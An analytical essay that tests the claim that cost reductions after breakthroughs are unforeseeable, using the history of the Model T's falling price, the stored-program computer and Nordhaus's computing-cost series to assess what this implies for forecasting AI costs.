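# Unforeseen cost reductions after scientific breakthroughs: the car, the stored-program computer, semiconductors, and what they show about predicting AI

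## What does the claim say, and what would show it to be true?

Many technologies start out affordable to only a few buyers, and some later become cheap enough for almost everyone. For example, AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), estimated that the computing power a dollar buys had probably grown tenfold roughly every four years for a quarter of a century. Some people conclude from histories like this one that nobody can know today what AI will cost, or what it will be able to do, a few decades from now.

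The argument usually rests on three cases. Carl Benz patented a petrol-driven car in 1886, and cars remained a luxury until mass production lowered their price. The stored-program computer, designed in the mid-1940s, keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data, so one machine can do any calculation that someone writes a program for. Semiconductors are materials, such as germanium and silicon, whose conductivity engineers can control. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, made the first transistor from one in December 1947, and manufacturers later fitted whole processors onto a single chip.

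### The argument in steps

1. A basic breakthrough makes a new technology possible.
2. Large cost reductions follow.
3. People at the time of the breakthrough did not foresee those reductions.
4. So nobody can foresee the cost reductions that will follow a breakthrough in AI either.

The first three steps are historical claims that can be checked against prices and old forecasts. Step 4 is an inference that goes beyond this evidence in two ways. It generalizes from three cases to a new one, although people remember these three precisely because their prices collapsed. It also assumes that because forecasters did not foresee those collapses, forecasters today cannot foresee a similar one. But a forecaster in 1900 lacked the data and methods available today. The engineer T. P. Wright published the first well-known law of falling production costs in 1936, nine years after Ford stopped making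 the Model T.

The conclusion is also odd, because anyone who accepts the argument expects AI to become much cheaper, which is itself a forecast. At most, people can't foresee how far or how fast the cost will fall, or what they will do with cheaper AI.

Some versions of the claim use the term "scientific revolution" instead of "breakthrough". Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, used that term in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) for an episode in which a field replaces its basic theory and concepts with incompatible ones, as astronomers did when they put the sun instead of the earth at the centre. The car was not a revolution in this sense. The transistor depends on quantum mechanics, which was one, but physicists had completed that revolution some twenty years before Bell Labs built the device. The argument therefore needs the loose sense of the term, in which any founding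 breakthrough counts. Whether science caused the cost reductions at all is a separate question. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Thompson and Spanuth (2018) attribute the computer's rise from a specialised to a universal device partly to breakthroughs by scientists such as John von Neumann and Alan Turing, and partly to a self-reinforcing economic cycle.

An early text on AI used some of the same history to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves about every four years and used the assumption to date the arrival of machines with human abilities. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, knew that the trend had depended on a run of radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then large-scale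 integration. He saw enough new technology coming to sustain progress for several more orders of magnitude. For anything beyond that, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". (Cars come into the essay only in a list of inventions that would have overwhelmed people had they all arrived in one year.)

Solomonoff did expect foresight to fail eventually, but for a different reason, which was that machines would join the research that makes machines cheaper. In his model, the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the research community, human and artificial together, and the community grows with the money spent on machines. The equations reach infinity in a finite time, about 4.6 years at his highest rate of spending and 21.5 years at a hundredth of that rate. In the abstract of a 2006 lecture at Dartmouth College, included in *Abstracts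 of Selected Publications*, he compared predicting events after that point to guessing what the universe was like before the Big Bang. His argument rests on a mechanism peculiar to AI, so it would hold even if people in 1900 had correctly predicted the price of cars.

### Four meanings of "unforeseen"

Step 3 carries most of the weight, and "did not foresee" can describe four quite different situations.

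The claim may mean that nobody predicted any fall in price. A single forecast of a fall, dated before it happened, would refute this. A lack of such forecasts supports the claim only if people at the time were publishing price forecasts, since otherwise they may just not have been interested in predicting prices.

Or forecasters had the direction right and the speed wrong. To establish that, a historian needs a number with a date on it and the later price in the same units. Solomonoff's essay supplies the number. Halving every four years means a fall of about 16 percent a year, and at that pace, as he worked out, a thousandfold reduction takes about 40 years. The growth that AI Impacts estimated for the quarter-century up to 2015 means a fall of about 44 percent a year, and a thousandfold reduction in 12. Solomonoff foresaw cheap computing and was still badly wrong about when it would come.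 (By the 2006 lecture he had shortened the halving time to about 18 months.)

People may also predict the price correctly but fail to foresee the uses. The evidence would be an accurate price forecast, alongside lists of expected uses from the same period that missed what buyers actually did with the product. Such a case bears on a related claim, that nobody can foresee what cheap AI will be used for. It doesn't support step 4, which is about costs.

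The last possibility is that a few people predicted the fall in cost and others did not believe them. Forecasts alone cannot show whether others believed them, so the historian also has to look at which factories people with money planned, which orders they placed and which patents they declined to file. In that case, some people had foresight, and the difficulty was recognising it. But one correct forecast among many may be luck, so the historian also has to count the optimists who turned out wrong.

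Famous quotations are poor evidence for this claim. People repeat remarks that later became funny, so the ones in circulation are a sample of the worst. Many have no firm source, and many are about the next year's market rather than prices thirty years later. Readers can test a dated forecast because it gives a quantity and a deadline. In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain would then cost ten million dollars. He projected that twenty years later the hardware for a machine with human problem-solving ability might cost as little as several hundred thousand dollars. In an afterthought he added that his estimate of the present cost might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10.

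### Which price?

Whether a price fell, and by how much, depends on the measure of price. The nominal price is the amount on the price tag. The inflation-adjusted price corrects that amount for the general rise in prices. The quality-adjusted price also corrects for changes in what the product does. Price per unit of function is the product's price divided by some measure of its output, such as calculations per second.

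An invented example shows how much these can differ. A printer costs $1,000 and prints 10 pages a minute. Ten years later its successor costs $1,200 and prints 60, and prices in general have risen by half. Suppose building the extra speed into the old printer would have cost another $1,000 at the time.

| Measure | First year | Ten years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal price | $1,000 | $1,200 | up 20% |
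| Inflation-adjusted price | $1,000 | $800 | down 20% |
| Quality-adjusted price (after inflation) | $2,000 | $800 | down 60% |
| Price per page-per-minute (after inflation) | $100 | $13.33 | down 87% |

A forecast that printers would cost about the same in ten years would look sensible on the first line and badly wrong on the last. Which of the lower two lines is the better measure depends on how the product is used. Price per unit of function treats one printer with six times the speed as equal to six printers, which suits a print shop but makes little sense for a household that prints a letter a week. The measure often suits computers, because more computing is so often worth having, but it does not suit cars, since a car with twice the top speed does not replace two cars.

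The quality-adjusted line follows a method that *The Methodology of Quality Adjustment* (Gordon, 1990) describes in its account of how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles price indexes. Statisticians add the cost of the improvement to the old model's price and divide the new price by the total. Whether a change counts as an improvement depends on its value to the user, but statisticians usually base the size of the correction on the manufacturer's costs. They often lacked the information the method requires. In 1965, when one model replaced another in the consumer price index, they ignored the difference and compared the two prices directly in 61 percent of nonfood cases. In another 34 percent, they dropped the item from that month's calculation.

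Both shortcuts can hide a fall in price. If a better model arrives at the old price, direct comparison records no change, although buyers get more for their money. The specification for colour televisions covered the cabinet and the size of the picture tube but not remote control or automatic tuning, so it could miss those improvements. Gordon also names errors that can hide a price rise. Some new models are worse than the old ones, and a manufacturer that wants to play down a price rise may exaggerate the cost of added equipment. Before 1947, the only capital goods in the producer price index were motor vehicles, farm machinery and office furniture. Despite this early coverage of cars, statisticians in the 1950s corrected car prices only for accessories that had once been optional extras at a stated price.

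This matters for step 3 because people read the price figures available at the time. They also failed to measure some of what they failed to foresee. A fair test compares a forecast with the later price, using the forecaster's own measure.

### Two laws of falling cost

Two regularities offer a way to forecast costs without knowing which inventions will bring them down. The experience curve, or Wright's law, ties cost to production: each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage. As a formula,

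C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, C₁ is the cost of the first unit, and b sets the steepness. With b at 0.32 each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent, so if the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the 1,024th about $11.

The generalised Moore's law ties cost to the calendar. Moore's law proper is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval; the general version holds that a technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year:

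C(t) = C₀ · (1 − r)^t

Here C₀ is the cost today, t is the number of years, and r is the fraction by which the cost falls each year. With Solomonoff's halving every four years, r is 0.16.

If cumulative production grows at a steady percentage rate, the two formulas give the same path, so past data can't be used to distinguish them. Their predictions differ when that growth rate changes. If production stopped, for example, the experience curve would predict no further fall in cost, while the generalised Moore's law would predict that cost keeps falling. Tests on past data can show how well each formula forecasts. If either works, a forecaster can get the cost roughly right without knowing about any future invention, and step 4 fails as a general rule.

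### Rosenberg on uncertainty

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg gave the most serious reasons to doubt that foresight improves once an invention works. He discussed this in a 1996 paper, "Uncertainty and Technological Change", and a later essay, OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*. He argued that as a technology moves from basic research to design and then to market, equally hard questions replace the ones that get answered. The largest is what people will use the new capability for. His argument contradicts the common assumption that uncertainty shrinks along the way.

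One reason is that an invention's value often depends on other inventions that do not exist yet or that nobody has connected with it. The laser transformed telephony only when combined with optical fibre. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000. The modest predictions for computers in the late 1940s were about vacuum-tube machines, and Rosenberg thought the world would be far different if computers had stayed that way. The Internet, in his account, simply appeared once enough computers existed.

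People also judge a new device by the business they already know. Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on the laser, recalled that Bell's patent department at first refused to patent it because light waves had never mattered to communications. The *New York Times* reported the transistor in a small item in its weekly radio column and mentioned hardly any future use except better hearing aids. Rosenberg warned against feeling superior about such failures because he saw little reason to think later generations would do better.

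Rosenberg's examples are good, but nearly all of them are about uses, and none is a failed price forecast. They are also all failed predictions. He says in the OpenMind essay that the list could go on almost without limit, but that doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody has listed the successful predictions. The patent story supports both sides, since the department could refuse only because somebody at Bell had thought the laser worth patenting. A newspaper's choice of page reflects what an editor thought was news that day.

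Uncertainty about a technology's uses can make its future cost uncertain too. An experience curve predicts cost from cumulative production, which depends on what people use the technology for. In 1948, someone could have known the correct curve for transistors but expected them to go into hearing aids, and so planned for a million. If a trillion were eventually made, that forecast would have missed about twenty doublings of production. If cost fell 20 percent with each doubling, the predicted cost would be nearly ninety times too high.

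## How did the car become cheap, and who expected it to?

### From Otto's engine to the Model T

Nikolaus Otto, a former travelling salesman with no training in thermodynamics, built a four-stroke engine in Germany in 1876. Its piston draws in fuel and air, compresses the mixture, moves out again as it burns, and returns to clear the exhaust. Compressing the mixture before lighting it gets more work from the same fuel. Otto's engines ran on coal gas and were far too heavy for a carriage, so customers used them to drive workshop machinery. Carl Benz fitted a small petrol-burning version to a three-wheeled carriage in 1885 and patented the vehicle in January 1886. He sold about 25 over the next seven years.

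Twenty years later, cars were much better but still very expensive. *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry* (Raff and Trajtenberg, 1996) found that the average model on sale in the United States in 1906 cost $3,290. Every model cost more than $336, the country's output per person that year.

A few makers had tried to sell cheaper cars. Ransom Olds brought out a small car at $650 in 1901, and Henry Ford's two-seat Model N appeared in 1906 at $500. The Model T followed in October 1908. It cost $850 with an open five-seat body, and the full range ran from $825 to $1,000, according to Invention & Technology's *Unplanned Obsolescence*. The Model T therefore started out more expensive than Ford's previous car. American factory workers earned an average of $518 in 1908, based on figures in *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2025), so the $850 car cost about twenty months'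 wages.

The Model T stood out for how much car buyers got for their money. A strong, light steel alloy kept its weight down to about 1,200 pounds, so a small engine was enough. Its high ground clearance suited country roads, most of which were dirt, and farmers could repair it themselves.

### Where the savings came from

*How Ford built “an efficiency engine” around the Model T*, by the engineer Brian Potter (2025), is the best short account of Ford's methods. Ford's machinists cut parts to a typical tolerance of 1/64 of an inch, so that any part would fit any car. Workers could then bolt parts together without needing a skilled fitter to file each one until it matched its neighbour. Ford also stopped testing engines before mounting them, reasoning that an engine would work if its parts were correct and correctly assembled.

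Some savings came from the design. Ford cast the block of his four-cylinder engine in one piece, which saved the extra time and metal that most makers used to cast the cylinders singly or in pairs and then join them. He also began stamping the crankcase and rear axle housing from sheet steel in a press, instead of casting them in steel. Stamping was cheaper, but his engineers needed eleven months to make it work for the crankcase.

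High production volume then justified buying machines that could do only one job, such as painting wheels or drilling a cylinder block. The cost of such a machine is fixed, so the cost per car falls as the factory makes more cars. In 1916 Ford scrapped a failed piston-making machine that had cost $180,000. Spread over the 260,722 cars the company built in 1914, the loss comes to 69 cents a car. A company that built 2,000 cars a year would have lost $90 on each. High volume also justified local assembly plants, which cut freight costs because a railway wagon that held three or four finished cars could carry parts for 26 cars.

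The moving assembly line came late in this sequence. On 1 April 1913 Ford's managers took the workers who had each been building a whole magneto (the device that makes the ignition spark), stood them in a row and gave each one small step to perform. The time per magneto fell from 20 minutes to 13, and within a year to five. Lines for other parts followed:

| Task | Before the line | After |
|---|---|---|
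| Magneto | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Transmission | 18 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Engine | 594 minutes | 226 minutes |
| Final assembly of the car | 12.5 hours | 93 minutes |

These are large reductions, but the labor they saved explains little of the fall in price. The engine and final assembly lines together saved about 17 hours of work per car. In January 1914 Ford announced a wage of five dollars for an eight-hour day, and at that rate 17 hours cost less than $11. The price had already dropped from $850 to $600 by 1913, before most of the lines were running, and it dropped by another $240 in the next three years. The lines must have helped mainly in other ways, by getting more cars out of the same building and by keeping stocks of parts down to six to ten days' supply.

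Together, the methods put Ford far ahead of his rivals. According to figures quoted by Eli and colleagues, his company made about 20 cars per employee in 1914, while the other American carmakers together averaged about four. The others mostly built bigger and more elaborate cars, so the comparison overstates Ford's advantage. Each price cut brought in more buyers, and the extra volume made the next specialized machine worth buying.

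### How far the price fell

Potter gives prices for the Model T up to 1916, and the blog Chicago Boyz gives $290 for 1925. These prices can be corrected for inflation because Raff and Trajtenberg published a car price index both with and without an inflation adjustment. Dividing the unadjusted index by the adjusted one shows that consumer prices rose about 1.9-fold between 1908 and 1925.

| Year | Price of the five-seat Model T | In 1908 dollars (approximate) |
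|---|---|---|
| 1908 | $850 | $850 |
| 1911 | $780 | $740 |
| 1913 | $600 | $550 |
| 1916 | $360 | $300 |
| 1925 | $290 | $150 |

The list price fell by 66 percent in 17 years, or about 6 percent a year. After inflation, it fell by 82 percent, or nearly 10 percent a year, halving about every seven years. Ford had made seven-eighths of the cut in the list price by 1916. But the inflation-adjusted price halved again after that, because Ford took off another $70 while prices in general rose by about 60 percent.

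William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne fitted an experience curve to these prices in a 1974 *Harvard Business Review* article. They found an "85 percent" curve, meaning that each doubling of total output cut the inflation-adjusted price by 15 percent. Other figures roughly agree. Eli and colleagues found that the inflation-adjusted price halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921, to a quarter of its starting level. Over the same years, total production rose from about 10,700 to about five million, just under nine doublings. A 15 percent cut with each doubling would have reduced the price to 24 percent of its starting level.

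The curve ended because buyers began to want a different car. By the mid-1920s Chevrolet could build a more comfortable one at close to Ford's costs, and Ford stopped making the Model T in 1927. Ford's factories were so specialized for that design that they needed a year of retooling before they could produce its successor, according to *Limits of the learning curve*, AcaWiki's summary of the 1974 article. Abernathy and Wayne concluded that a company that pursues low cost single-mindedly loses some of its ability to innovate. Forecasters face a related problem, because an experience curve describes the cost of making a product and can't be used to predict when people will stop buying it.

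### The whole market, corrected for quality

The Model T changed so little that its price alone is a fair guide. Other cars changed a great deal, so Raff and Trajtenberg had to separate cheaper cars from better ones. They collected the prices and specifications of more than 11,000 models on sale between 1906 and 1940, taking every second year, mainly from tables that trade magazines printed for the annual New York motor show. For each pair of neighbouring years in their data they then estimated an equation of this form:

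ln(price) = constant + b₁ · (length of wheelbase) + b₂ · (engine power or size) + (terms for the axle, clutch, brakes, drive and springs) + a · D

D is 0 for a car from the earlier year and 1 for a car from the later year, so the coefficient a measures how the price of a car with given features changed between the two years. The percentage change is e^a − 1. Between 1906 and 1908, for example, a was −0.36, so the price of a car with the same features fell by 30 percent.

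Linked together, these steps show that the price of a car of given quality fell slightly more than 5 percent a year after inflation, so that it was 15 percent as high in 1940 as in 1906. The average price of the models on sale, not adjusted for quality, fell 3 percent a year. Raff and Trajtenberg attributed that part of the decline, 60 percent of the total, to better manufacturing ("process innovation") and the remaining 40 percent to better cars.

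They rightly advised caution about this split. Ford's one-piece engine block was a design change that made manufacturing cheaper, so it belongs on both sides. Competition and cheaper materials can also lower prices without any innovation. The 5 percent figure is also flawed because it counts each model equally, however many people bought it. By 1926 half of all cars on American roads were Fords, yet Ford's few models barely affect the average. An index for Ford alone stood at less than half the general one in 1922–24, so the general index understates how far prices had fallen for ordinary buyers by then.

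The average also combines very different rates. Quality-adjusted prices fell by about 11 percent a year from 1906 to 1918, but by only about 2 percent a year from 1918 to 1940. The rate from 1906 to 1918 was roughly half that of personal computers between 1982 and 1988, when their quality-adjusted price fell by 20 to 30 percent a year. Raff and Trajtenberg joined their index to Gordon's figures for the postwar decades and found that nearly all of the fall in price came before the 1920s. They calculated that if the earlier rate had resumed in 1944 and lasted for fifty years, a car of constant quality would have cost $582 in 1994. Anyone who extended the trend from 1940 would have predicted far too large a fall in price.

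### The same car abroad

Europeans invented the engine and the car, but Americans were the first to buy cars in large numbers. The United States had fewer than 50 cars per 10,000 people in 1910 and more than 1,800 in 1930. Eli and colleagues asked why other countries lagged so far behind. The gap was much smaller for other inventions, so a general American taste for new goods cannot fully explain it. In 1929 Germany had 30 percent as many telephones per person as the United States but only 4 percent as many motor vehicles.

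Their main comparison is with Canada, which was similar to the United States in many ways and had a Ford plant just across the river from Detroit. In 1919 Manitoba had 524 cars per 10,000 people, while North Dakota, just across the border, had 1,261. Canada was poorer than the United States on average, but ten American states had lower incomes than Canada, and in 1929 every state except Alabama had more cars per person. The three economists used newspaper advertisements to show that a Model T cost 20 to 50 percent more in Canada than in the United States, and 20 to 150 percent more in other countries. Tariffs account for much of the difference. Canada charged 35 percent on imported cars until 1926, and even Ford's Canadian plant never matched Detroit's prices.

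As the Model T spread, car ownership in the United States grew faster in rural states than in urban ones. Between 1908 and 1915, cars per person grew by 2,050 percent in the most rural quarter of the states and by 840 percent in the least rural quarter. Farmers, who had seen the car as a toy for the rich, were buying it as a tool. Eli and colleagues do not claim that the Model T explains all of this. Rural areas might have caught up anyway, and good roads were both a cause and a result of car ownership. War also held Europe back after 1914, though neutral Switzerland lagged as well.

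These comparisons suggest that a scientific or technical breakthrough does not by itself determine later prices. Engineers everywhere had the same engine, and by 1914 anyone could read about Ford's factory. The price of a car still depended on tariffs, market size and whether a company could copy Detroit's methods. Morris, the leading British carmaker, did not install its first moving assembly line until 1934.

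### Who expected a cheap car?

Many Americans expected the car to become cheap. The historian James Flink found in *The Car Culture* that predictions of a cheap, reliable car for the masses became common shortly after 1900. By the time Ford founded his company in 1903, he could have taken the idea from any of a large number of newspaper and magazine articles. An examiner at the US Patent Office wrote in early 1901 that belief in the car's future was "as common as it is usually vague".

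Hardly any of these predictions came with a price and a date, so they are hard to score. The nearest thing to a price came in 1903, when the magazine *Motor Age* complained that customers were asking for a car at about $400 that would go four to six times as fast as a horse and buggy. Ford got the Model T below $400 in 1916. In the early 1900s, though, most carmakers were moving toward more expensive cars. The average price of cars from members of the main manufacturers' association rose from $1,170 in 1903 to $1,784 in 1905, because the members could sell every expensive car they made and saw no reason to accept smaller profits on cheap ones.

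Albert Pope, then the country's leading maker of bicycles and cars, did give a date. In late 1900 he predicted that "inside of ten years" there would be more cars in America's large cities than there were horses in them at the time. On the available estimates, he was wrong about New York, the largest of those cities. Flink cites an estimate that horses dropped 2.5 million pounds of manure a day on its streets at the turn of the century. At about 15 to 30 pounds a day per horse, the city had at least 80,000 horses and perhaps twice as many. At the end of 1909 the whole of New York state had 26 cars per 10,000 people, according to the working-paper version of *The Model T* (Eli, Hausman and Rhode, 2023), which comes to about 24,000 cars. Even if that number had doubled in the following year, the state would have had fewer cars than the city had horses when Pope made his prediction.

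But Pope was right about the direction and probably only about a decade early. At the start of 1923 Manhattan had 19,773 Model Ts, less than a fifth of its cars, so it must have had at least nearly 100,000 cars in all. Pope also had cars to sell, and his statement went out through a financial news agency, so it was partly an advertisement. Many of the other people Flink cites were in the car trade too. Flink set out to correct historians who had portrayed the carmakers as lone heroes, and he did not count the doubters. His evidence still shows that the idea of a cheap car was familiar before anyone knew how to build one.

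Some well-known stories point the other way. In the most popular one, a banker warns Ford's lawyer in 1903 not to invest in the new company because "the horse is here to stay" and the car is only a fad. No document from 1903 supports this story, so it is best treated as an anecdote. In a surviving letter from that year, John Anderson, another of the original investors, told his father that the demand for cars was "a perfect craze". Historians usually date Ford's promise of a car "for the great multitude" to between 1903 and 1906, but Eli and colleagues note that the earliest known source is a company magazine from June 1913, when the Model T was already a success.

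In *Story of the Automobile* (1917), the financial writer H. L. Barber claimed that nobody, "not even the inventors", could have foreseen how big the industry would become. He was describing the size of the business rather than the price of a car, in a book that encouraged readers to look for similar investments. He added that in the early days no banker would believe in the car as an investment, which is more plausible, though he gives no names or dates.

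People predicted how cars would be used reasonably well, but were much worse at predicting the side effects. Writers around 1900 expected workers to commute from suburbs and farmers to drive their produce to market, and both happened. An 1896 *Scientific American* article argued that traffic would flow more freely once motor vehicles replaced streetcars. Others looked forward to clean air, since cars leave no manure. According to Flink, nobody foresaw that exhaust would become the more dangerous pollutant, or that private cars would end up costing the public more than trolleys and railways would have.

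### The warnings of saturation

While some people predicted a car for everyone, others kept saying that the market was full. A newspaper article of the late 1940s, *Automotive Industry Still Stumps Experts as Car Numbers Increase*, lists the best-known warnings. In 1904, when the industry made 23,000 vehicles a year, leading financial experts said it had expanded too far. In 1908 the country's largest investment house refused to back a merger of two carmakers because it thought sales had reached a "saturation" point. In 1921 an investment adviser said the country would not have more than 12 million vehicles until cars could run on coal dust or some other cheap fuel, and a Cleveland banker put the limit at 20 million.

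The article names none of these people, and the stories from 1904 and 1908 deserve little weight without better evidence. The investment house was probably J. P. Morgan's, which considered financing a merger of Buick and Maxwell-Briscoe in 1908. But a bank can turn down a merger for many reasons, and the article gives only one.

The 1921 warnings are easier to trace. The banker was probably Leonard Ayres, an economist at the Cleveland Trust Company, which published a 32-page booklet that year, *The Automobile Industry and its future* (1921). Car sales had collapsed in the recession of 1920–21. The journalist Merryle Rukeyser reported in *The Financial Situation*, a July 1921 column in *Vanity Fair*, that some people in the industry wondered whether cars would die out as bicycles had. He asked several executives where the business would be in ten years. One expected it to lead the world. Another,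 a vice-president, rejected the idea of market saturation but doubted that passenger car sales would return to their 1920 level within five years.

Car production passed its 1920 level within two years. American and Canadian factories built about 1.9 million passenger cars in 1920 and about 2.4 million in 1922, and talk of a saturated market died down, as Financial History (2015) recounts. By early 1924, Time magazine remarked that the industry had "consistently confounded conservative judgment". The government counted 9,211,295 registered motor cars in 1920, according to the Orange County Plain Dealer's *Autos Increase 22 Per Cent in 1920* (1921). By January 1927 there were more than 20 million, according to a newspaper report of that month, *America's Motor Car Limit*, so both of the limits from 1921 had been passed in less than six years.

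The reason given for the limit of 20 million was that only about 20 million families could afford a car. But that number depends on what cars cost. In Raff and Trajtenberg's index, the quality-adjusted price fell by about a third between 1922 and 1928. Anyone who assumed that prices would stay at their 1921 level would have set the limit too low, even with perfect knowledge of family incomes.

As with the transistors and hearing aids, underestimating sales also means overestimating cost. Ford eventually sold 15 million Model Ts. Someone in 1908 who knew the 85 percent curve but expected him to sell only 100,000 would have predicted a final price roughly three times too high.

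Official forecasts were also too low. In 1938 the federal roads agency expected 33 million vehicles by 1960, and the country passed that figure more than a decade early. In 1946 the agency predicted about 39 million for 1950, but there were already 41 million before 1950 began. Optimists were wrong too, although people quote their mistakes less often. H. F. Kingsley, a speaker at a Chicago trade show, said around the end of 1926 that the country would easily reach 40 million cars within fifteen years. In 1941 the total was only about 34 million, including trucks and buses. In 1929 an economist predicted twice as many new vehicles for 1930–34 as the industry built, because he had not expected the Depression.

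Forecasters predicted that cars would become cheaper, but not how quickly. The evidence for this is mostly forecasts of how many cars there would be, because almost nobody published a price with a date. The belief that cars would become cheap was widespread, and the doubters were mainly people with money at stake, such as bankers and manufacturers whose expensive cars were selling well.

These predictions began around 1900, about fifteen years after Benz built his car, so they don't show what people expected in 1885. But in 1900 nearly all of the fall in price was still to come, and Ford had not yet founded the company that would bring it about.

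## Did anyone foresee cheap computing when the stored-program computer appeared?

### From cables to memory

The engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built ENIAC for the US Army at the University of Pennsylvania. When the Army showed it to the press in February 1946, it could do about 5,000 additions a second. But operators had to rewire it for each new problem, which often took days.

Suppose an operator wanted ENIAC to print the squares of the whole numbers. Each square can be computed from the one before by addition alone. For example, 16 plus twice 4 plus 1 makes 25. Each of ENIAC's adding units held a ten-digit number. The operator would put 4 in one unit and 16 in another, run cables to carry digits between them, and set switches so that the 4 was sent twice. More cables carried the pulses that started each step when the previous one ended. To print cubes instead, someone had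 to draw up a new wiring plan, pull out the cables and plug them in again.

A stored-program computer keeps the same task in memory as a list. If cell 20 holds the latest square and cell 21 holds its root, the list might read:

1. Take the number in cell 20.
2. Add the number in cell 21 twice.
3. Add 1.
4. Put the result in cell 20 and print it.
5. Add 1 to the number in cell 21.
6. Go back to step 1.

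To print cubes, the operator feeds in a different list of instructions. The machine stores each instruction as a number, so a program can also change its own instructions. A program that adds up a thousand figures needs only one "add" instruction, because it can raise the cell number in that instruction by one after each addition.

Some machines already kept their programs outside the wiring. The Mark I, which IBM built to the plans of the Harvard physicist Howard Aiken, read its instructions from punched tape. According to Invention & Technology's *Father Of The Computer Age*, it could run many different programs but took 0.3 seconds to add and six seconds to multiply. No tape reader of the time could have supplied instructions fast enough for ENIAC. Electronic memory could, so a stored-program machine could be as flexible as the Mark I and as fast as ENIAC.

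### Who designed it, and who built it first

The mathematician John von Neumann set out the design in June 1945 in his "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC", a plan for ENIAC's successor. He had joined Eckert and Mauchly's project as a consultant the year before. Herman Goldstine, the Army's representative on the project, circulated the report with only von Neumann's name on it. Eckert and Mauchly protested that the team had worked out the main ideas together, some of them before von Neumann arrived. Eckert could cite a note from January 1944 about a calculating machine that would store numbers and control information on rotating discs. Historians still disagree about how much of the design that note contains. Von Neumann's clearest contribution was to describe the machine's logic separately from its circuits, so other engineers could build it from whatever parts they had.

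The dispute affected costs as well as reputations. In 1947 Army lawyers decided that circulating the report counted as publishing it, and the deadline for a patent had already passed. Anyone could therefore copy the design for free.

British groups built the first working stored-program computers. On 21 June 1948 a small test machine at the University of Manchester ran a program of 17 instructions and found the largest factor of 262,144 (other than the number itself) in 52 minutes. Its memory held 1,024 binary digits, or bits, as spots of charge on a cathode-ray tube. EDSAC, which Maurice Wilkes's group built at Cambridge for other scientists to use, ran its first program on 6 May 1949 and printed a table of squares.

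### What the design made cheaper

The stored-program design made it much cheaper to change a machine's task, and so to serve many users with one machine, but it did not make vacuum tubes or relays any cheaper. A change to ENIAC in 1948 came close to an experiment on the design's effects, because the components stayed the same. Its users stopped rewiring it for each problem and instead set coded instructions on banks of switches that had been meant for tables of numbers. The machine could not alter these instructions, but otherwise it now worked much like a stored-program computer. Changing the task became cheaper because it took hours rather than days. Each calculation cost more, because the machine now did one step at a time instead of several at once and ran about six times slower.

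The stored-program design did save some parts, as EDSAC used about 3,000 tubes and ENIAC about 18,000. Some of that saving came from a new kind of memory, in which numbers circulated as pulses of sound through mercury, and some came from doing one operation at a time. But engineers could save parts this way only once, and the saving was tiny compared with the fall in cost that followed.

### How far the cost of computing fell

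Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 ways of calculating, from pencil and paper to the personal computers of 2006. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, needed a unit that would fit all of them. He set the speed of a person working by hand at one, which roughly means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two in 80. For the earliest machines he used the time they took to add. For later ones he used broader measures, such as this formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

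power = [6 + log₂(memory) + (word length)/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

Halving both times doubles a machine's power. Doubling its memory adds only 1 to the top line, so memory counts for much less than speed. For modern computers, Nordhaus used benchmarks, which are standard sets of demanding programs. He linked the different measures using machines that had scores on more than one.

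Errors could build up in a chain of measures like this, so he checked it. A colleague had a Dell computer do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula, and 410 billion times by the linked index.

Nordhaus calculated cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding running costs. The table shows the median machine for each period. The last column gives the cost of as much computing as a person does by hand in a million seconds, or about 278 hours.

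| Period | Power (by hand = 1) | Cost in 2006 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1 | 458 |
| Late 19th century | 6.5 | 146 |
| 1900–39 | 18 | 92 |
| 1940–49 | 1,670 | 26 |
| 1950–59 | 118,000 | 0.76 |
| 1960–69 | 2.9 million | 0.034 |
| 1970–79 | 75 million | 0.00059 |
| 1980–89 | 150 million | 0.000047 |
| 1990–99 | 40 billion | 0.00000002 |
| 2000–06 | 840 billion | 0.00000000014 |

(Nordhaus printed the figure for the 1950s as $76.40, but the growth rates he gives elsewhere imply 76 cents.)

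The cost of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion from 1850 to 2006, and nearly all of that fall came after the Second World War. Nordhaus estimated that the cost fell by 0.6 percent a year before 1945, a rate statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by about 36 percent a year from 1945 to 1955. The rate slowed to about 19 percent a year between 1975 and 1985, then rose to about 52 percent in the following decade. By comparison, the Model T's price fell by nearly 10 percent a year after inflation.

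The figures from before 1945 are rough, and estimates of the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, but this hardly matters when the total change is in the trillions. AI Impacts compared an earlier version of the series, from 2001, with others and found similar long-run rates, about a tenfold gain every five or six years since the 1940s, although several of the data sets draw on Moravec's. It also warned that the scale on one of the 2001 version's charts appears to be wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used processor prices and test scores to cover the period up to 2022. They found that the cost was still falling rapidly, but more slowly since the mid-2010s.

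### Did the architecture cause the fall?

Nordhaus's statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944, which seems to support the case for the new design. But the test could not distinguish 1944 from nearby years, and no stored-program computer ran until 1948. Electronic calculation, better relays and the beginnings of software arrived in the same few years, so the date alone cannot show which of these developments mattered most.

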